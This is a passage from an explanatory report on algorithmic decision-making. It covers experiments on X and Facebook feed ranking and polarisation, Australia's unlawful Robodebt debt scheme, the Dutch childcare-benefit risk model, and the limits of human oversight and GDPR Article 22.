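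### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments test whether feeds change people's opinions at all, by whatever route, which is a simpler question than Russell's. For some time the best evidence suggested they did not. In a study published in *Science* in 2023, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. As Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recount in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, the change substantially altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

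Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether had different results. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving during the 2020 election appeared to reduce support for Donald Trump, although this result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Something on the platform seemed to influence people even with the algorithm switched off.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological order. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected, although companies often defend engagement ranking as giving people what they want. When the researchers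 instead ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, there was less anger and hostility, but users might then see more posts they already agreed with.

A more recent study of X, formerly Twitter, supports the same conclusion. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how researchers surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. They then compared each user's "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts the user chose, with the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with the user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers say this is because people often respond to things that make them angry, and the algorithm counts the response as interest.

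Neither comparison shows whether using such a feed for months changes people. The Stanford result is weak evidence against the idea that feeds have changed their users to match the content they show, because users' values would then probably match their feeds more closely. But a feed could also change what people click on without changing their values.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tested the effect of hostile posts directly, without needing X's cooperation. Participants installed a browser extension. Whenever they loaded the "For You" feed, the extension intercepted a batch of 35 posts, five of them advertisements, before the posts appeared on the screen. A language model identified the political posts, and the researchers' server rescored and reordered them. Posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility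 to the other party moved up the feed for some participants and down for others.

As the paper's title says, reordering posts on X altered affective polarisation, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The method is persuasive because the researchers changed only the position of particular posts. The result shows that the order of a feed can affect how people feel about their political opponents, but not what effect X's own ordering has, because the researchers chose the new order.

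Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own feed algorithm in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one. They recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, asked which feed they had been using, assigned them at random to one of the two and paid them to stay on it. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 people completed a final survey. Assigning people without regard to their earlier choice let the researchers run two experiments at once. About half of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed switched it off.

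Switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions to the right. About 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky positively, and 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.

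An index combining all the questions about policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. That shift would move a person from the median opinion to about the 55th percentile. This is a small change in one person's views, but it took only seven weeks, and X has many users. Party allegiance and affective polarisation did not change.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. The same index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

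The positive result therefore rests on the smaller group, people who had chosen to leave the default feed before the experiment began. They were slightly older and better educated than the rest and more likely to use X for serious news. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for such differences and still found the effect, but they could not rule out unmeasured differences in personality. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, but the sample was too small to establish this firmly.

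### Why the results differ

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts that people follow. Several hundred participants used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and about 22% of those in the chronological one. News organisations wrote 11% of the posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 27% in the chronological one. The algorithm raised the proportion of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and that of liberal posts by much less.

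People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, and accounts that someone follows still appear in a chronological feed. When the researchers checked what a chronological feed would have shown these people, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. People who switched off an algorithm they had been using, perhaps for years, kept the accounts they already followed.

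If the same thing happened on Facebook and Instagram, it would explain why the 2020 study found no effect, because that study only switched the ranking off. This is plausible but untested. Facebook users follow friends and relatives as well as strangers, and Gauthier and colleagues say that other platforms need their own experiments on switching an algorithm on. The platforms' rankings may also have been very different. Facebook had stopped rewarding angry reactions shortly before the election, so the ranking the academics switched off may have been milder than the one Facebook's data scientists had complained about. Meta also helped to run the 2020 study, whereas the researchers on X worked independently. This meant that they had a smaller sample and had to take most participants' word for which feed they had used.

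Reranking hostile posts changed affective polarisation, but switching X's whole algorithm on or off did not, and this difference is harder to explain. One likely reason is that a switch changes many things at once. X's algorithm showed users more activists and more entertainment but far fewer news reports, and the effects of these changes may have partly cancelled out. Reranking moved only the kind of post most likely to make people dislike the other party. Milli and colleagues found that hostile tweets made users feel worse about the other side, but the feeling users report about a tweet may be gone when they are surveyed weeks later.

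The results also depend on which questions are asked, because a person can form a view of a new criminal investigation in an afternoon but may have voted for the same party for 30 years. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers who studied X works, suggests that political identity may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks. For the same reason, the 2020 study's finding of no effect on polarisation is weak evidence about slow changes.

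None of these experiments tested Russell's claim that users would become easier to predict. The researchers measured opinions and feelings instead. In the X experiment, people used the site more with the algorithm on, but a feed full of popular posts would have that effect even on someone whose tastes never changed. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. People who discover an activist and follow her may also want the same things as before, and have simply found someone on X who supplies them.

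### Whether anyone intended the effect

The experiment compared two feeds, and the difference that the researchers found is consistent with two explanations. Elon Musk may have had the algorithm tilted to the right. He had owned X for more than six months when the experiment began, and he publicly endorsed Trump about a year later. But an algorithm that maximised engagement would produce the same tilt if conservative activists happened to attract more replies and likes, even if nobody at the company intended it.

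Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company. Such a tilt can therefore arise without him, but the tilt of 2023 may have had a different cause, since a platform can change its algorithm at any time without telling anyone.

Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a definition that would distinguish planned influence from accidental influence. A recommender exploits its influence on a user if it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. In a simulation, a researcher can train the system with and without that effect and compare the results. Nobody can do this with the real users of X, because nobody can stop a feed from affecting them. The nearest practical substitute is the method proposed by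 Carroll and colleagues, in which a company builds a model of its users from records of their past behaviour and tests each new recommender on the model before releasing it. A company that did this would know how its feed was likely to affect people, and it could no longer claim that the effect was an accident if it released the feed anyway.

X had published its source code a few months before the experiment, but source code alone does not show what a trained model has learned or why staff preferred one version to another. With Facebook, the evidence about intentions came from internal memos. A survey of users can establish that X's feed moved people to the right in the summer of 2023, but no survey, however large, can show whether anyone intended it. Users would have given the same answers whether Musk had ordered the change or it had resulted from optimizing the algorithm for clicks.

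## Robodebt in Australia

Australians know in unusual detail what their officials intended with Robodebt, whereas no outsider can tell what X's staff intended with their feed. Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that, from 2015 to 2019, used a simple calculation to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits. Ministers wanted to recover overpayments, but many of the debts were false and the method behind them was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. The overview chapter of its report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

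Two departments shared the work. Human Services paid benefits, under the name Centrelink, and recovered overpayments. Social Services looked after policy and the legislation.

### How averaging created a debt

The tax office gave Human Services the income that each person's employers had reported for a financial year. A program compared this with the income the person had declared to Centrelink each fortnight while on benefits. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person and told them to explain the difference online.

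If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the tax figure, the program used income averaging. It divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight as if the person had earned that amount, and treated any difference as an overpayment. The department added a 10% penalty, which it called a "recovery fee".

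Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and draws benefits from January to June while earning nothing. She declares everything correctly. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year at A$1,000 each, including the 13 in which she had no income. Suppose also, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit falls by half of any income above A$150 a fortnight. The program then calculates:

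false debt per fortnight: (1,000 − 150) ÷ 2 = A$425

false debt over 13 fortnights: 13 × 425 = A$5,525

With the penalty, the department would demand A$6,077.50 from someone who owed nothing. If her employer had given the dates as July to December, the program would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight in that period and nothing to the rest, and there would have been no debt. The result could therefore depend on how carefully an employer had filled in a form years earlier.

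Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Human Services had occasionally used it before Robodebt, usually when the recipient agreed that it matched their real income. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so that they had support when they needed it. An expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. He added that governments had amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work. Robodebt penalised people for the uneven earnings from this work.

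### The reversed burden of proof

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay information. Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by requiring recipients to prove that Human Services had not overpaid them.

The woman in the example would need payslips up to five years old, although the department's website told people to keep them for only six months. Her employer might have closed or might refuse to help. Staff had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letter to make people use the website.

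She could also end up with a debt by answering truthfully. If the website asked her to confirm that she had earned A$26,000 from that employer that year, the truthful answer was yes, but nobody warned her that the program would then average the figure and raise a debt. Other people never saw the letter because the department had sent it to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. According to the department's own figures, by 27 January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of the people put through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

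### The money and the harm

The government announced the scheme in its May 2015 budget as the main part of a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and later added five more years. After the full launch in September 2016, Human Services sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its staff had previously reviewed in a year.

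The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a royal commission, had earlier put the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, Shorten, who was minister for government services when the Royal Commission reported, quoted its estimate that running the scheme and dealing with its consequences cost the Commonwealth A$971 million.

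Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026) reports that in 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother. In other cases the department withheld part of people's current benefits, seized their tax refunds or sent debt collectors. Some people first heard of their debt from a collector.

The Royal Commission knew of several people who died by suicide after the department raised alleged debts against them. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) states that by July 2017 Alan Tudge, then the human services minister, knew of at least two such deaths in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor. The department had known since 2015 that one man who died had reported suicidal thoughts, but his file lacked the "vulnerability indicator"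 that should have alerted staff. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says these indicators were applied inconsistently and often lapsed.

### Who knew that averaging was unlawful

The idea for Robodebt came from Human Services' compliance branch, where managers were under pressure to find more overpayments. In June 2014 they wrote that the law did not prevent it, relying on a section that allows income averaging only in particular circumstances. They weren't lawyers, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew at that point that they were wrong.

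By the end of 2014, before any minister had approved the scheme, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The Department of Human Services had also tested averaging against manual calculations and found that just over 95% of the debts came out differently.

In January 2015 Social Services repeated its objections. Human Services responded by removing the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from its draft proposal. The version that reached Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, still said that the scheme would need new legislation, and he signed it on 20 February. Less than two weeks later, a draft for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. The final version said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The Royal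 Commission pointed out that the honest alternative was to ask Parliament to change, retrospectively, the rules under which people had already received benefits, and that Parliament might well have refused.

Officials received a further warning from their own pilot in 2015. About 60% of the people in it did not respond, so the full scheme would probably raise most of its debts by averaging. Staff drafted a report on the pilot for Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, but a manager stopped it from going to her. The Royal Commission could not establish whether this was because she preferred to hear the results orally or because her staff were afraid to give her bad news. In 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. She wrote to Campbell directly in January 2017 and, in the Royal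 Commission's view, Campbell failed to engage with her concerns.

By then, newspapers were carrying many reports of people with false debts. Human Services had never obtained legal advice on averaging, and while Campbell was away, her acting replacement asked for it. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had work on the advice stopped because she feared that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, might learn that the scheme was unlawful.

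The Ombudsman was already investigating. Social Services gave him a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, saying the department could average someone's income "as a last resort" if they provided no information. The opinion cited no statute or case. The department held back its 2014 advice until he pressed for it, then claimed that Human Services had since addressed the objections by letting people correct the tax figures. But the original proposal had already allowed people to do this. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available, and ministers used his report to answer their critics.

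The "last resort" argument is right that an agency has to do something when people ignore its letters, but their silence is not evidence of which fortnights they worked. The woman in the example would have earned nothing from January to June whether or not she opened her post.

In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. The department never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft.

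### The court cases and settlements

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal if they understood how the debts had arisen. Several tribunal members set debts aside because income averaging alone could not prove them, and a decision of 8 March 2017 held the practice unlawful. Human Services did not appeal. It corrected the individual cases but kept averaging other people's income, which was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level.

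Two Federal Court applications in 2019 forced a change. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March that averaging had no legal basis in the applicant's case. Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. But it sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who concluded in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without other evidence of steady earnings.

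The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that such data was not enough for a decision-maker to conclude that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts based on tax data alone. A class action began the same day.

The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the morning the trial was due to start. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the compensation at A$112 million, on top of the refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle a claim that followed the Royal Commission's revelations about what officials had known.

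### Findings against individuals

The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* quotes its explanation that an investigation "would not add value in the public interest". The NACC began an investigation in April 2025 and published the results on 11 March 2026.

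The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two people who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. According to the commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), she left the 2014 legal advice out of the department's first response and later made statements about the scheme's history that she knew were misleading.

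Neither will face prosecution on the basis of this investigation. The commission decided that the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because criminal courts cannot use key admissions made to its investigators.

The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. The Royal Commission had concluded that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal position had apparently changed, and had rejected part of his evidence as untrue. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said the new findings cleared him on both points. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption commission blamed the departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading. The two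 inquiries applied at least partly different tests, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

Public servants also faced disciplinary proceedings. By mid-2024, investigators had found seven current and former officials in breach of their duties, and seven more cases were still open. Those still employed could receive penalties ranging from a reprimand to demotion.

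### What automation contributed

Human Services kept control of Robodebt's central calculation, although the scheme's name suggests a machine acting on its own. The calculation, called averaging, was a division sum that officials had chosen and could do on paper. They could also stop using it, and after the bad publicity they suspended it from February to August 2017 for people who had received a first letter but had not completed a review. The department then resumed averaging for this group.

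Staff made the same errors when they did the work by hand. In 2015, before the online system existed, Human Services ran a manual version of the scheme that greatly increased its use of averaging. In 2017 Tudge required a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income, and by 2018 the department was hiring large numbers of temporary workers because the online process had failed. The later scheme was much less automated than the one launched in September 2016, but it was just as unlawful because staff applied the same rule.

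The software made some mistakes that nobody had chosen. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. These were ordinary bugs, and the department had launched the system with known problems and without testing the screens on users. The low cost of automation mattered more than these bugs. The expected savings depended on removing the compliance officers who used to phone people and check with employers, and who would have discovered that the woman in the example had been out of work since December.

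Robodebt is therefore a very clear case of institutional control, and the autonomy claim explains nothing important about it. But it is poor evidence about systems that learn, because its fault was visible in the rule itself. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. An expert would have found Robodebt's fault in a few minutes. A model trained on past cases may treat some group of people wrongly without containing a visibly faulty rule, so publishing code, as X did, may not reveal the problem.

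Officials could still test such a model as Human Services tested averaging in 2014, by comparing its results with cases that staff had worked out by hand. They would not need to understand how the model works, but they would need to know the correct answers. For a debt calculation, they can get these from payslips. Correct answers are much harder to get for a learned risk score, such as those with which Dutch officials selected childcare benefit claims for human review, because nobody knows whether a claim is wrong until someone has investigated it.

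## Dutch childcare benefits and the officials who checked the model

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a learned risk score to choose which applications for childcare benefit its officials should check by hand. During those years it also labelled parents as fraudsters over minor mistakes and demanded tens of thousands of euros back from them. In this affair, which the Dutch call the *toeslagenaffaire*, the demands that ruined families came from a repayment rule and a campaign against fraud, both of which could operate without the algorithm. The algorithm did discriminate, and people often describe the affair as a case of algorithmic discrimination.

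Since 2005, parents who work or study have been able to claim the benefit if their child attends a registered nursery or childminder. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the state reimburses up to 96% of the cost for a low-income household and 33.3% for a high-income one. The tax authority pays in advance and works out the final amount afterwards. A mother who gets a pay rise in June may therefore owe money at the end of the year without having done anything wrong. Officially, the risk model was meant to catch errors before payment so that such debts would not build up.

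### How the model scored an application

Staff at Toeslagen, the benefits arm of the tax authority, built the model in 2013 for childcare and rent benefits. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from Alexandra van Huffelen, the responsible state secretary, is the fullest public description of the model. Staff gave the software earlier applications that officials had found correct or incorrect, along with a list of indicators, facts about an applicant that might help to tell the two apart. For childcare, these included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and nursery.

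The software then calculated how well each indicator separated correct from incorrect applications. If applications went wrong more often when the nursery was far away, it found the distance at which the difference appeared, for instance 10 kilometres, and gave the indicator a weight. The sharper the separation, the more the indicator added to the score. A small parental contribution to the childcare bill was often a strong sign of error. An indicator common among correct applications could lower the score.

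Every month, just before payment, each new or changed application received a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials checked only the highest-scoring applications. An employee told the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that they checked the top 100, while a written statement from Toeslagen said that officials in principle checked everything above 0.8 and then the next highest. The number checked depended on how many staff were free, so an application that went through without a check in a busy month might have been held back in a quiet one.

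Staff chose the inputs and the software set the weights, as with other learned risk scores, so the model had a modest autonomy of means. Amnesty International calls it a black box that changed its own workings "independently and autonomously", which is accurate about the weights but makes the system sound more mysterious than it was. Toeslagen gave the data protection authority eight scorecards from between 2016 and 2019, which listed the indicators and the points each one carried. Toeslagen's data specialists could read them, but the officials who dealt with parents had no such access, because of a decision about who should see what rather than a limit of the mathematics.

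### Nationality and the training examples

One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A dual Dutch-Turkish national, for example, counted as Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score by an amount that depended on the other indicators, but it could not produce a high score alone. According to the state secretary's letter, Toeslagen included the indicator partly because of a much-publicised fraud by Bulgarians at the time, and also because staff had found that foreign applicants struggled with the forms and made more mistakes.

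The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. This is hard to accept, since two applications that differed only in citizenship could get different scores. A better defence is that the indicator did predict errors, at least at first, and that the model was meant to find errors. But a foreign parent's right to the benefit generally depends on lawful residence, and the data protection authority found no indicator for that on the scorecards. It concluded that less intrusive means were available and that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

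The examples may also have misled the model. Toeslagen kept adding cases that officials had reviewed after the model selected them. The state secretary conceded that officials wrongly reduced the benefit when parents did not send in documents or Toeslagen failed to record them properly. If such cases went into the training data as incorrect applications, the model would have learned from the office's own mistakes. Suppose officials check 100 applications from citizens and 100 from non-citizens, and each group contains 10 real errors. The papers of 5 honest citizens and 20 honest non-citizens also go missing, perhaps because more non-citizens misunderstood the letter. The training data would then contain 15 applications marked incorrect from citizens and 30 from non-citizens, and the model would rate non-citizens as twice as risky.

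The citizenship indicator became less predictive as the model received more examples of correct applications from non-citizens, possibly because Toeslagen had improved its website and offered help in other languages. Retraining showed that citizenship no longer predicted anything useful about childcare applications, and Toeslagen removed the indicator in October 2018. The rent model stopped using it after April 2019. A deputy ombudsman had questioned the indicator as early as 2013 and, after Toeslagen explained it, had said that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. Toeslagen removed it five years later for a purely statistical reason, and nothing in the training procedure would have removed it if it had still predicted errors.

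Toeslagen regularly evaluated the model's technical performance and what it yielded, but the state secretary admitted that Toeslagen had not thought enough about the results as a whole. It did not describe the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare applications to an outside advisory committee until late 2019. Non-citizens, single parents, city dwellers and families with incomes below €20,000 made up a disproportionate share of these applications. Some of this follows from the benefit, which pays most to people on low incomes, but the state secretary could not rule out that the model had added a bias of its own.

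### The rule of full repayment

A high score led to a manual check and a delay. Amnesty International describes the immediate effect as a suspension of payments. According to the state secretary's more precise account, new applicants could wait up to several months for their first payment, while existing claimants kept their old amount and waited only for the increase they had requested. A delay of months could itself put a poor family into debt, but much larger debts arose when the official found something wrong.

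A missing signature on the childcare contract was enough for the tax authority to reclaim everything it had paid. So was a parent's failure to pay her own share of the bill in full and on time. Suppose a low-income mother has childcare costs of €15,000 a year. The state pays 96%, or €14,400, and she owes the nursery the remaining €600 but manages only €500. If the tax authority had based the benefit on the €14,900 that the nursery actually received, she would have been entitled to €14,304:

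repayment in proportion: 14,400 − 14,304 = €96

repayment under the all-or-nothing rule: €14,400

The second figure is 150 times the first. A high-income family that made the same mistake would have had to repay about €5,000, because it would have received less in benefits. The rule therefore hit the poorest families hardest even when the authority applied it to everyone equally. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

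If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and she had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically assumed intent or gross negligence. She then lost the right to repay in instalments. The mother in the example would have exceeded both limits. According to Amnesty International, the authority used the €3,000 limit simply to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

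Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The journalist Heikkila interviewed a mother called Leysner, who at first thought her tax bill was a big mistake that would soon be corrected. The ordeal lasted nine years. The bill and her own mother's cancer diagnosis drove her into depression and burnout. She separated from her children's father, and her son sometimes went to school with a hole in his shoe.

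### Fraud investigations outside the model

Many of the worst-treated families came to the authority's attention by another route, through a joint team known as CAF. The team looked for people who organised benefit fraud and concentrated on childcare businesses. It started from tips, for instance from the police or a health service, about problems such as implausible timesheets or a childminder with too many children. It then collected information on all the parents who used the business.

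The tax authority told the data protection authority that CAF did not use the model to choose its cases, although it sometimes looked up the scores of parents it was already investigating. In these investigations, officials themselves introduced nationality. After a tip about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they retrieved the details of all 6,047 applicants who had it. In one internal email, an official proposed listing the year's applications by "ethnicity" and comparing them with the previous year's to see whether anything looked odd. The tax authority later said he had meant nationality. In 2022 the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that officials handling claims could see an applicant's second nationality on their screens, but that the data protection authority had not found that they selected people by it.

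The authority had to show that its new fraud detection methods recovered enough money to cover their costs. Amnesty International calls this a "perverse incentive" to seize as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were true.

Without the model, officials would still have applied the all-or-nothing rule to every parent whom CAF investigated and to anyone they checked for other reasons. Toeslagen used the model only before payment, so it played no part in the checks made after each benefit year ended. Without the rule, the model would still have led to more checks and longer delays for non-citizens and poor families than for others. That is discrimination and a real harm, but the mother in the example would have owed €96. The model affected which parents officials checked, but the consequences of a check depended on the rule and the fraud policy. Like Robodebt, the affair mostly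 supports the institutional claim.

### Resignation, fines and compensation

Four advisory bodies had warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. Officials stopped using the model in November 2019 because they needed the staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. In July 2020 Toeslagen's management shut it down permanently because it did not comply with European data protection law. Management controlled the model throughout and could have made the same decision in any of the previous seven years.

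A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month. Prosecutors had already decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authority. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 of them had received the money, a total of at least €570 million. Complicated procedures and changing political demands slowed the remaining payments, and some parents faced waiting years. Amnesty International objected that the flat sum did not compensate parents for the discrimination itself.

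In November 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) lists three violations: keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities without needing them, using nationality in the risk model, and using it in the search for organised fraud. The minister admitted all three. A further fine of €3.7 million followed for a separate list of suspected fraudsters, on which the tax authority had recorded at least 244,273 people. Both fines came out of public funds and were tiny compared with the compensation, so they mattered mainly for their findings. The regulator still had the tax authority under intensified supervision in March 2026, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026).

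### What the reviewing officials could control

At Toeslagen, an official reviewed every application the model selected and could approve it. This was formally human oversight, but the officials did not know why the model had selected a file or, according to the state secretary's letter, what its score was. They compared the application with the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something seemed wrong.

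Hiding the score helps guard against automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it, because an official cannot defer to a number she never sees. But she knows that the file is on her desk because the system flagged it as suspicious, and she has no way to judge whether the flag is reasonable. If she knew the main reason was that the nursery was 12 kilometres away, she could ring the parent, learn that it was next to the parent's workplace, and release the payment.

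Even a well-informed official could not have detected the discrimination from the files she reviewed. Suppose 40 of the 100 files she reviews in a month come from non-citizens. The model might be biased, or non-citizens might have made 40% of the serious errors. She cannot tell which, because she never sees the applications that the model let through. To find out, she would need a random sample of all applications. If the sample showed that the model held back 4% of the correct applications from non-citizens and 1% of those from citizens, non-citizens who applied correctly would be four times as likely to have their money delayed as citizens who did.

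Toeslagen could have attempted this comparison, because over the years its officials also reviewed some applications chosen at random. It used the results to improve the model's predictions. Only the organisation could carry out the check that mattered, and it already had the data.

### When human review works

Expertise alone does not protect people from automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy still fell from 82% to about 45%. The radiologists could examine the evidence directly, whereas a benefits official has only a form and whatever the parent sends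 in.

Oversight worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about suspected child abuse and neglect see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling the system could require a supervisor's approval. Staff did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's allegation and could look up the family's history, so they could judge the risk themselves.

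The fault in Allegheny was an accident, not a controlled experiment, and it produced errors that were relatively easy for reviewers to notice. A score that is badly wrong about one family conflicts with the rest of the file. Individual review is much less suited to catching a small penalty applied to every non-citizen, because each score looks plausible and the pattern appears only when someone adds up the cases.

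In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and drew a more sweeping conclusion, that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*). He also argued that such policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate, since an agency can point to the official who signs off each case. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they begin. The Allegheny case shows that his conclusion is too strong as a general rule, but his proposal is sound because it would require an agency to find out beforehand which kind of error its staff can catch.

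Kandikatla and Radeljić put more faith in the individual overseer. They want overseers to have rigorous training, regular reviews and enough authority to challenge a system's output, with closer supervision where the risk is higher. They acknowledge that a person placed in the loop may be blamed for failures she could not have prevented. Under their framework, a trained official with real authority would have reviewed each risky childcare application, but she would still have lacked the random sample.

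Toeslagen itself drew some of these lessons. In 2020 it began to develop a replacement that selects applications by fixed signs. One sign is a rent that changes three times in quick succession, which may mean that the tenant does not know which figure to enter. The new model has no learned weights, and its designers chose not to reuse the old examples. The official knows why the model selected a file and tells the applicant, so each has something specific to check or dispute. In September 2021 Toeslagen decided to try this on 500 rent benefit applications. The design would not reveal whether the signs affect one group more than others, so the comparison with a random sample would still be necessary.

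### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Because of the word "solely", an organisation can try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends and then saying that a human made the decision.

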